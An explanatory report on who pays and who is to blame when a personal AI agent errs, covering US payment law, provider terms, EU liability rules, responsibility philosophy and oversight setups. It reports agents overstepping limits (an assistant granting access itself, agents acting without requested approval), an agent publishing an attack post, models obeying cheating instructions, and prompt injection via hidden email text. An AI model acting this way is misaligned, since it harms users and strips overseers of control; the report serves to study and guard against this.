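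According to the Mondaq briefing, she can still dispute a card purchase if she didn't accept the goods or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. If the assistant orders the wrong sofa with her credit card, she can refuse the delivery and dispute the charge, and the shop usually bears the loss. She has no such right when the assistant sends money straight from her account to the wrong Martin.

The card networks also promise that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised payments. This is more than the law requires, but it doesn't cover payments that count as authorised. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees might avoid the card networks and pay with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. If Ruth's agent did this, she might save a little on each purchase but lose her right to dispute it.

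Wire transfers have traditionally fallen outside Regulation E, but that may be changing. Dryhurst and Mezzino (2026), in *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims*, describe a Bank of America customer who accepted a video call from someone posing as bank staff. The caller took control of his phone and moved $106,000 to another bank. The customer reported it within minutes, but the bank refused to pay because it classed the transfers as wires. A court ruling now gives such customers a way to claim under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements. An attacker who plants text for a customer's AI agent to read also uses the customer's own access against him, though the method is different.

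The worst account for Ruth to choose would be the one she uses for her garden business. Regulation E covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes, while state commercial law applies to business payments. The Mondaq briefing explains that under that law, if the bank and the customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment normally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. Citi's online agreement covers sole proprietors, and customers who accept it acknowledge that its security procedures are reasonable.

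| Loss of $2,000 | Personal account or debit card | Credit card | Business account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads her | Ruth | Ruth, unless she can refuse the goods | Ruth |
| Agent exceeds its instruction | Ruth, unless she had told the bank to stop it | Probably Ruth, unless she can refuse the goods | Ruth |
| Stranger hijacks the agent | Unsettled: $50 or less, or all of it | Unsettled: $50 or less, or all of it | Usually Ruth |
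| Thief uses a leaked login or card number | Probably the bank, above her limit | Probably the bank, above $50 | Usually Ruth |

### Claims against the provider

If the bank doesn't have to pay, Ruth may turn to the company that supplied the assistant. That company designed the software and can fix the fault, but it usually wrote the contract too. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes one large provider's commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Ruth is a sole trader, so she might have accepted similar terms without noticing that they differ from the consumer version.

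Many online services also require customers to settle disputes by private arbitration and forbid them to join a class action. At a meeting held by the Consumer Bankers Association in autumn 2025, participants from banks, technology companies and consumer advocacy groups doubted that many people would pursue small claims on those terms. Ruth would have to show what went wrong inside the product, and an expert's report could easily cost more than her $2,000. If the same fault cost 10,000 customers $2,000 each, their combined $20 million claim would be worth a lawyer's time, but the ban on class actions would stop them from bringing it together.

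Such terms may not fully protect the provider. In November, Hill (2026) reported that a senior enforcement lawyer for the state of New York had warned a banking conference that consumers might bring product-liability claims against the maker of an agent that mishandles their money, whatever the terms of service say. Product liability makes a company responsible for a defective product without requiring proof that it was careless. One federal court has already let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

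American courts generally reserve product liability for injuries and damaged property, and leave purely financial losses to contract law. A payment to the wrong Martin is a purely financial loss, so Ruth would have difficulty bringing a product liability claim. She would have a stronger claim if the provider had advertised a spending limit that didn't work, because she could then argue that it broke its promise or misled her. State and federal authorities can also act against deceptive advertising without each customer having to sue.

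The card networks are starting to impose duties of their own. Visa requires companies that offer payments by agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match them and keep records of each transaction. The Mondaq briefing notes that compliance doesn't prevent users from suing these companies. The records could be the best evidence Ruth gets. If they show a $500 limit and a $2,000 payment, she no longer has to explain how the model works.

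Congress is considering the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers a different kind of harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose companies that build agents, and businesses that run them, to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It responds to cases such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Even if it passes, it probably won't help a customer whose agent used a valid login to pay the wrong person.

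### What a shop can hold her to

Target's customer agreement now treats purchases made through AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). That prevents Ruth from arguing that she never placed the order, but doesn't by itself stop her from returning the goods like any other customer.

Even without such a clause, an agent's order would probably bind Ruth. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or UETA, a model law from 1999. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as any program that can start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. That definition fits Ruth's assistant, though the drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

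Section 10 of the same law deals with errors. Suppose Ruth types 400 lavender plants instead of 40 on a nursery's website, and the site gives her no chance to correct the order. She can cancel it if she promptly tells the nursery, follows reasonable instructions for returning the plants, and makes no use of them. The nursery can't remove this right in its terms.

If the assistant enters 400, Ruth faces two obstacles. The section covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another party's electronic agent. Ruth typed nothing, so she would have to persuade a court that her software's mistake counts as her own for this purpose. She also loses the right if the site offered a chance to prevent or correct the error, and almost every online shop has a page for reviewing the order. A court might say that Ruth had no real opportunity because the assistant clicked through that page, but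 the section doesn't require the shop to check whether a person is looking at it.

That leaves the general law of mistake, under which she could normally get out of the contract only if the nursery knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order for 400 plants might raise suspicion if it came from somebody with a small balcony, but it would look normal coming from a garden designer.

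### When somebody claims against Ruth

So far Ruth has been the one asking for money back. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts the case lawyers cite most often, in which the business that used the AI was the defendant. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

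The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and binds only the parties, so an American court could ignore it. But its reasoning is persuasive, and it applies to Ruth as well as to an airline. If Mrs Keller had accepted the assistant's $4,200 quote, Ruth would probably have had to do the work at that price and lose $600. Because Mrs Keller phoned first, Ruth can still correct the quote. A customer who realises that an offer is a mistake usually can't accept it and insist on the lower price.

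California's law AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites it as part of a wider move to assign responsibility. The law applies to Ruth as a user and to her provider as a developer, but it doesn't make either of them automatically liable. Ruth could still argue that she took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the provider caused it.

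The same article quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that contracts between companies "do not bind consumers or regulators". A client who suffers a loss through Ruth's assistant never agreed to the provider's terms, so they can't prevent him from suing the provider. But they may prevent Ruth from recovering from the provider what she pays him. If he sues only her, because she is the one he knows, she could end up paying for a software fault she couldn't fix.

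### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If Ruth lived in Berlin, she would be a deployer when her assistant answered her clients, but not when it bought a sofa for her flat. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, so being a deployer would make little practical difference for someone using an email assistant.

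The exclusion also doesn't protect her from claims, because it releases private users only from duties under the Act. A nursery with an unpaid order would sue her under ordinary contract law. The Act doesn't provide compensation either. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025.

The main law for claiming compensation from producers is the new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which could help a user whose provider holds nearly all the records. A company can't exclude this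 liability in its terms, so a clause making the user "solely responsible" would have no effect on such a claim.

The Directive is much less useful for lost money. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't cover any of the three $2,000 payments. It also excludes, to different degrees, property and data used professionally. If an assistant permanently deleted Ruth's family photographs, she might recover the cost of restoring them, but she couldn't claim under the Directive for her clients' garden plans. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave users of a project such as OpenClaw with nobody to claim from.

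### The losses that remain with her

On both continents, Ruth bears the loss from most ordinary mistakes. Her bank probably won't refund a payment that the assistant sent to the wrong place or made too large, and her provider's terms may exclude liability for it. A shop may accept a return, but a restaurant can't do the same for a missed booking. That is why the investor whose assistant booked a table without asking owed $200.

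She also pays if she reports a theft late. She has 60 days to report a theft that appears on her statement, and half of the incidents in Manifold's record stayed hidden for longer than that. Not all of those incidents were bank losses, but they suggest that someone who leaves her accounts to an assistant could easily miss the deadline, perhaps more easily if the assistant also reads her statements.

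Many losses are too small or too uncertain for any of these rules to matter. Nobody will arbitrate over the $12 of travel insurance on her train ticket. If the man with the pond has hired another gardener, Ruth can't prove that a prompt answer would have won her the job.

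## How much blame an individual can fairly carry

The $600 that Ruth might have lost on the Keller quote doesn't show that she did anything wrong. Blame is a judgement about how a person behaved, and it normally requires both knowledge and control, whereas a duty to compensate determines who bears a loss. A shop replaces a faulty kettle without anyone thinking worse of the shopkeeper, while somebody who leaves an agent alone with her clients' files for a month may deserve criticism even if no harm results.

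### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody meets these conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. An ordinary machine gives its operator that control, because its manual tells her what it will do. If she uses a candle properly and burns down her house, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
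3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither of them has enough control.
5. It is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has no defect in the usual sense, since it learns by trial and error and has to make some errors. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thinks law and morality have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

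The third step needs adjusting for Ruth's assistant, because its model usually doesn't learn while it works for her. The assistant is unpredictable instead because it acts on whatever text it comes across, including its own notes. Nobody at the provider could have predicted that it might use an old price list for Mrs Keller's quote, so the rest of the argument still applies.

### Fault that comes earlier

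The main reply is that Ruth might be to blame for what she did before the quote went out at 10:42 on Tuesday, even though she had no control over the assistant at that moment. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him for drinking and then getting into the car. Ruth might likewise have been at fault for choosing the assistant, for telling it to "answer the Keller enquiry" without mentioning prices, or for leaving it to work unwatched. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. For agents it is close to the main point, because most of the choices people can make about an agent come before it acts.

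Blame depends largely on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. Matthias doesn't think statistics help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. But foreseeing a general risk seems to be enough in some cases. The owner of a dog that has bitten people is at fault if she lets it off the lead in a playground, even though she doesn't know whom it will bite next. Likewise, it is enough if Ruth could have foreseen that an assistant with access to her old files might quote an old price, without foreseeing the figure of $4,200. A provider that knows how often its agent fails can also be at fault for not disclosing it.

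Leaving an agent unwatched isn't always a fault, though. Matthias points out that if an expert could stand beside every machine, nobody would need the machine. Ruth can let the assistant sort her labels all day without watching it. She is at fault only if she leaves it alone with something that could do serious harm and that she could easily have checked or withheld.

Some harm will still be nobody's fault. Even if Ruth chooses carefully and gives clear instructions, and the provider tests thoroughly and publishes the results, the agent could still do something harmful that neither had reason to expect. That is a responsibility gap, but a much smaller one than Matthias described. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost, for example through taxes and insurance.

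### When not knowing is no excuse

Ruth's most natural defence is that she didn't know. Whether it works depends on why she didn't know. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs because he hasn't read a journal for 20 years. For a user of an agent, most cases depend on whether she had reason to suspect that there was something to find out, whether she could have found out with reasonable effort, and whether she would then have acted differently.

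Ruth believes that read-only access to her mailbox is harmless, but this is a weak excuse if the help pages would have led her to refuse the access. Not knowing about the test results is a good excuse, however, because her provider never published them.

Some philosophers think ignorance is rarely culpable. In their view, Ruth is to blame for not checking only if she realised at the time that she ought to check. Most people who skip the help pages don't realise this, so hardly any of them would be to blame. The usual answer is that carelessness includes failing to notice what one should have noticed, and that a driver who never thinks of looking in the mirror is no less to blame than one who decides not to. This answer is more convincing for driving, where everyone has learned what to look for, than for personal agents, which people have used for a year or two at most. It is therefore fair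 to expect less of users now than later.

Deliberately avoiding knowledge is worse than failing to seek it. If someone suspects that her agent is lying to shops on her behalf but doesn't check because she likes the discounts, her ignorance is a choice and hardly reduces her blame.

### Whether delegation makes people less honest

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments to test whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could make more money by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three groups gave the job to a simple program.

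| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| They did it themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| They picked example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think vagueness makes cheating more comfortable. A person who writes "if I roll a one, report a six" can't avoid seeing that she is lying, but someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program.

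The 15% needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, so the effect isn't just a product of the dial. But the sums were at most 60 cents, and people may treat reporting a die roll differently from filing an insurance claim.

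Ruth types her instructions, and people appear to ask for less cheating when they type than when they use the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating according to the people who wrote them, and 40% did according to outside raters. In the die-roll task, people didn't ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human helpers.

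The human and AI helpers differed far more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat. Across the die-roll task and a second task about declaring income for tax, people told to cheat fully did so roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The four models tested obeyed such instructions about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Newer models have replaced all four and may refuse more often.

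If Ruth tells her AI assistant to "get the airline to refund me, whatever it takes", and the assistant invents an illness, she didn't ask for a lie, but her instruction left room for one. A human secretary would have been more likely to object. Ruth deserves some blame if the possibility of a lie occurred to her and she left the wording vague on purpose. If it didn't occur to her, she was careless at most. The provider also bears some responsibility, and Köbis and colleagues advise against designs that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction.

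### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. No instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but this came out only later.

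In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died, and American headlines focused on the pilots.

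Elish argues that these operators' mistakes, which she doesn't deny, hid those of designers, managers and regulators. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The technicians largely escaped blame, partly because they couldn't have known, and partly because the cases became widely known only after months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer.

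How much blame Ruth deserves for approving a harmful action depends on what she could learn from the prompt. If it reads "Permanently delete 312 messages from clients?" and she taps "Allow", the mistake is largely hers, because she had the information and the power to refuse. If the prompt mentions only a "clean-up script", or a hijacked agent describes a theft as a backup, she has almost no control over what happens, even though she can press the button. A bank or provider that then blames her because she approved the action is using her as a crumple zone, to absorb blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented.

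Blame is harder to assign when a person misreads an accurate prompt that is her fiftieth of a long day. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so someone taking ordinary care would probably have made the same mistake. Most drivers speed and can still be blamed for it, but they generally know when they are speeding, whereas a tired person who misreads a prompt doesn't know she has missed anything. Huang adds that a record can list 47 approvals without showing what they lead to.

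Ruth carries more blame than a pilot or a plant operator in one respect, because she chose her system, while they worked with the ones their employers gave them. She could also stop using it tomorrow, and may be able to reduce the number of prompts. Elish's idea is therefore a reason to blame her less for a click she had no real chance to get right, but not for her decision to rely on such clicks once she knew how little attention she paid to them.

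### How observers divide the blame

Experiments don't show that people simply blame the nearest human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
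|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money, with no method given | 50 | 74 |
| Neither the money nor the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the hacking. When participants in a further study also learned that a developer had skipped security tests, they rated the user less harshly, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, found something compatible with this in stories about driving, medicine and the military: people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Strikingly, though, a user who had asked for nothing harmful still scored about 50.

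An AI can't pay compensation for the share of fault assigned to it. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

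Three participants had divided the blame identically in a case where an editor's AI system leaked an author's manuscript: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They dealt with the AI's 15% in quite different ways.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

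The first participant passed the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before. Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the AI's share ends up with the user or the victim. Among the answers that had faulted the AI, blame leaked in 73% if the company ought to inherit the AI's whole share, and in 27% if a proportional increase is acceptable. The higher figure depends on a moral view about what companies owe, so the lower one is safer evidence of a bias.

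Ruth has particular reason to worry about this, because when an agent loses her own money or files, she is both user and victim and can be blamed as either. In a case about deleted data, participants placed an average of 41% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. The participants read short stories online and didn't discuss them as a jury would. Their answers suggest how much other people would blame Ruth, which may differ from how much blame she deserves.

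### The case for the user's responsibility, and the provider's

The first reason to hold Ruth answerable is that she freely chose to delegate, whereas the nursery that received an order for 400 lavender plants never agreed to deal with her software. She keeps the hours she saves, so it seems unfair for strangers to bear the cost. She also knows things that no provider can know, such as which of two Martins fitted her kitchen. Most importantly, third parties need someone they can hold responsible. If users could blame the software, the nursery would have to work out whether the model, a connector or an instruction had failed before it could ask anyone for money.

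These are good reasons, but most of them support a duty to answer and to pay. The fact that Ruth benefits from the assistant, or that the nursery can find her, doesn't show that she behaved badly.

The provider's position is different because blame depends on knowledge and the ability to prevent harm, and the provider has both. It sees failures across all its customers and can correct a fault for everyone at once. Its knowledge can also make staying silent about a fault much worse. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth knew that 90% of decisions by a tool used in care denials were wrong, and kept using it because few patients appealed. The company denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If the allegation is true, the insurer knew about errors that a patient could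 hardly have known about.

A provider can also spread the cost, an argument for liability that an American judge made about defective products in 1944. Suppose one user in 1,000 loses $2,000 in a year:

cost of covering every loss = $2,000 ÷ 1,000 = $2 per user per year

Ruth would barely notice a $2 increase in her subscription, but a $2,000 loss could ruin her month. The main objection to having providers cover such losses is that people take less care when somebody else pays. A provider could address this by having users pay a modest share of each loss, as insurers do. A volunteer project would probably struggle to afford this kind of coverage.

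Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a careless provider and a careless user together harm someone, the victim should be able to collect full damages from either. This would protect victims, because providers usually have more money. But if one of Ruth's clients lost $10,000 and a jury put only 20% of the fault on her, he could demand the full amount from her, and she would have to try to recover $8,000 from the provider. The rule would be fairer to individuals if only companies could be made to pay more than their share.

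### The operator who didn't look, and the user who did everything right

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun denies ordering the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh or reading it before publication. Even if that is true, the operator's own account justifies serious blame. According to the statement in the AI Incident Database, when the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told it to blog frequently.

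An insulting post about a real person was a foreseeable result of letting this agent publish freely, although nobody could have predicted that the person would be Shambaugh. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and push back, and a warning against cruelty and leaks followed by "everything else is fair game". The operator's ignorance was culpable, because the agent offered the information and the operator declined it.

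The operator's later inaction is harder to excuse. Once the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator knew something had gone wrong and could have stopped the agent at any time, but it kept running for six days after the attack. There is no responsibility gap for those days, since the operator had both knowledge and control.

Tom, a hypothetical retired teacher, chose a well-known assistant, kept its recommended settings, installed every update and read every prompt. When his residents' association asks him for the minutes of its last meeting, the assistant shows him "Send minutes to 40 residents?" and he approves. The assistant also attaches a medical letter that a neighbour had sent him in confidence. The prompt didn't show the attachment.

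Tom isn't to blame. He could have refused the message, but he had no sign that he should. He would bear some blame if the prompt had named the file, because he knows what is in his mailbox and can't rely on the provider's instructions for that. He would also bear some blame if it happened again. After one wrong attachment, he knows the prompts can leave out something important, so following the same instructions is no longer enough.

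Even if Tom is not to blame, he shouldn't dismiss what happened. Philosophers use the term agent-regret for what a lorry driver feels when he hits a child through no fault of his own. People would find it odd if he felt no more regret than a passer-by. Tom's neighbour can reasonably expect him to tell her what happened, ask the residents to delete the letter and find out why the assistant sent it.

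### What each of them owes

| What the user did | Blame | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care and had no sign of trouble, like Tom | None | Stop the agent, tell the people affected, keep the records and help to undo the harm |
| Missed something that modest effort would have revealed | Some | The same, with an apology and a share of the loss that reflects the fault |
| Gave the agent power over other people and chose not to look, like MJ Rathbun's operator before the attack | Serious | The same, with most or all of the third party's loss |
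| Learned of the harm and let it continue, like the operator afterwards | Very serious | All of the further loss, and an account of why it continued |
| Asked for the harm | Full | Everything a person would owe who had done it by hand |

The law may still make someone in the first row pay a third party. If so, the provider ought to reimburse that person when its product caused the harm, as with the missing attachment in Tom's case. Tom's neighbour shouldn't have to wait for payment while Tom and the provider argue about reimbursement.

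The more a provider knew about a problem, the more it owes. If it had no reason to expect the hidden attachment, it owes Tom a correction and probably compensation. But if earlier customers had complained about the same prompt, it is also to blame for the letter. The operator of MJ Rathbun can't shift much blame to a provider this way, because nothing on a screen stopped them from reading what the agent wrote.

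## Setting up delegation that a person can oversee

If Tom's assistant had worked from a folder that held only the association's papers, it would have had no medical letter to attach to the minutes. People are poor at catching bad actions one at a time, so much of the useful work of supervision happens before the agent starts. A sensible order is:

1. Choose a task whose worst outcome is bearable.
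2. Give the agent its own account, or a connection that can only read.
3. Set limits that the service enforces, on amounts, recipients, folders and time.
4. Approve the plan and every irreversible step.
5. Leave routine actions to an automatic reviewer.
6. Get a receipt that the agent can't alter.
7. Revoke the access and check that it has ended.

### Choosing the task

Ruth wants an AI assistant to help her sort enquiries, buy train tickets and answer clients. For each job, she can ask what would happen if the assistant did the most harmful thing its access allows. She might lose some money on the tickets or miss a customer among the enquiries. If the assistant answers clients by itself, it could promise prices she can't afford or tell one client about another's divorce. So she decides to delegate the first two jobs and have the assistant only draft the replies to clients.

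This choice protects her even if every later precaution fails. But the jobs she keeps for herself may be the ones where delegating them would have saved her the most time. She can also easily choose wrongly if she thinks about the task instead of the access the assistant gets. An assistant asked only to find an old receipt could reset her passwords if it can search her whole mailbox and open web pages.

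### A separate account or a read-only connection

Ruth creates a new mailbox for enquiries from her website and connects the assistant only to that. Her bookkeeping service and shops send password-reset links to her old mailbox, which the assistant can't open. She also makes the connection read-only, so the assistant can't send or delete anything if it misunderstands her. Gmail has no permission that allows drafting but not sending, so the assistant writes its replies in the chat and Ruth pastes them into her own mail program. Pasting ten replies a day, at half a minute each, takes her about an hour and 40 minutes a month.

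A read-only connection can still leak client details. If the assistant can also browse the web, hidden instructions in an email could get it to open a web address that contains those details, which would pass them to whoever runs the site. Some assistants also ask for permission to send email even if the user only wants to search. The separate mailbox is then the only protection, and it stops working if Ruth uses the new address to register for other services.

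Ruth also has to check that a restriction covers every way the agent works. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT requested approval before actions such as using Gmail. They found no permission settings in agent mode, where ChatGPT controlled a browser on a remote computer, and it opened Gmail there without requesting approval. Ruth should therefore keep that browser logged out of her main accounts.

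### Limits that the service enforces

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of a workplace assistant that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends letting an agent do one named thing for a limited time and having the application refuse everything else, whatever the agent's reason for trying it.

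Some card issuers let customers create extra card numbers with their own limits, so Ruth sets one up that works only for a single railway and allows at most $60 per purchase. She also limits the total to $200, because 50 purchases of $60 would come to $3,000, and has the number expire after 30 days. For files, she copies her current price list into a new folder and connects the agent only to that folder, so it can't open the old list that probably caused the wrong Keller quote.

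These limits don't prevent harm that falls within them, such as buying a $58 ticket for the wrong day. They can also be too tight. If fares rise to $65, the card issuer will decline every purchase, and Ruth may get annoyed and raise the limit to $500 so she doesn't have to think about it again.

Researchers have proposed many ways to enforce a user's rules inside the agent software. Michael and Roesner compared 21 such proposals from 2024 to 2026. Twelve kept the effort for users low, 11 wrote the rules precisely enough for formal checking, and 12 used deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code or the user decides without a model's judgement, but none did all three.

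The commercial agents mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they had little influence over. When the researchers set Claude to "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers could observe these products only from outside, and the products change quickly, but Ruth can't rely on a setting's name alone, so she should try each setting on something harmless first.

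### Reusing a consent within its bounds

Many agents offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a whole tool. If Ruth always allows file search because the assistant needs a plant list, it can later search her tax folder under the same permission. To prevent this, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a program that checks the calls an agent makes to its MCP tools. It describes each action by the source of the data, its destination, its sensitivity and the effect of the action, such as reading or deleting. An earlier consent covers a new action if

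new action ⊑ approved action

where ⊑ means "the same or narrower" in all four respects. If Ruth has approved searches in her "Prices" folder, a search in "Prices/2026" goes ahead. A search of her whole laptop triggers a new prompt, with several scopes to choose from. She can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, which ConLeash translates into rules that no later consent can override.

ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps in 984 prepared sequences of actions. Li and colleagues also had 16 people try both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. Participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but the ConLeash permissions were all limited in scope. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no prompt because earlier consents covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. It enforced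 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, and the failures involved vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

The sample was small, and more than half of the participants used agents every day. Their preferences also don't show that they would have refused more harmful actions. ConLeash may still avoid a weakness of the rules in Yan's experiment. People wrote those rules before seeing any action, and mostly chose "ask". ConLeash users choose the scope in response to a concrete request.

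ConLeash uses a language model to classify each action. Classification took 4.69 seconds in the tests, and an error can cause a needless prompt or a missed one. ConLeash also can't express "allow for today", so the service would still have to provide an expiry date.

### Approving the plan and the irreversible steps

If an agent reports only at the end, it may have built all its work on an early mistake. When each step succeeds with probability p,

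chance that all n steps are right = pⁿ

so an agent that is right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when stopping for a check saves time. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. People usually noticed a wrong result, went back to the beginning to find the first bad step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest. In simplified form, the researchers' model estimates

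expected time = time to check + chance of an error × time to find, correct and redo

for each stretch of work, and chooses the checkpoints that make the total smallest. An unreliable early step therefore gets a check soon afterwards, while the agent can take several reliable steps in a row.

Forty-eight participants then supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The average task took 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

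Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had more reason to look closely than Ruth usually will. Nobody in the main experiment had to approve every step, so it doesn't show how checkpoints compare with step-by-step approval. The model also accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible actions to future work, but suggest making checks on them compulsory however reliable the agent seems. Ruth's tasks often end with a payment, so a late check may be her most valuable one, even though it wasted a few seconds in the study.

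She therefore asks for a plan first, with the train, the date, the seller and the price. Correcting the wrong Friday at this stage takes a few seconds. Claude Code's users seem to take plans much more seriously than single commands. She then approves the final order, including any extras. The main drawback is delay, since the fare may rise while the assistant waits for her to look at her phone.

An approval is worthless if the agent can give it to itself, and an assistant that controls Ruth's browser may be able to click "Approve" for her. For riskier actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey on the user's phone. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their study of software practitioners that tools should also show users which actions they can reverse, and let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise,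 if Ruth refuses to buy a non-refundable ticket, the assistant might propose the same ticket from another seller.

### What to leave to an automatic reviewer

Most of the remaining actions are routine, such as opening a timetable, and Ruth doesn't need to see them. Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands that an automatic reviewer will probably catch more of them than she would. But relying on one gives her less control. The provider decides what its reviewer treats as dangerous, and in OpenAI's Codex, Michael and Roesner could turn automatic review on or off only for all tools at once.

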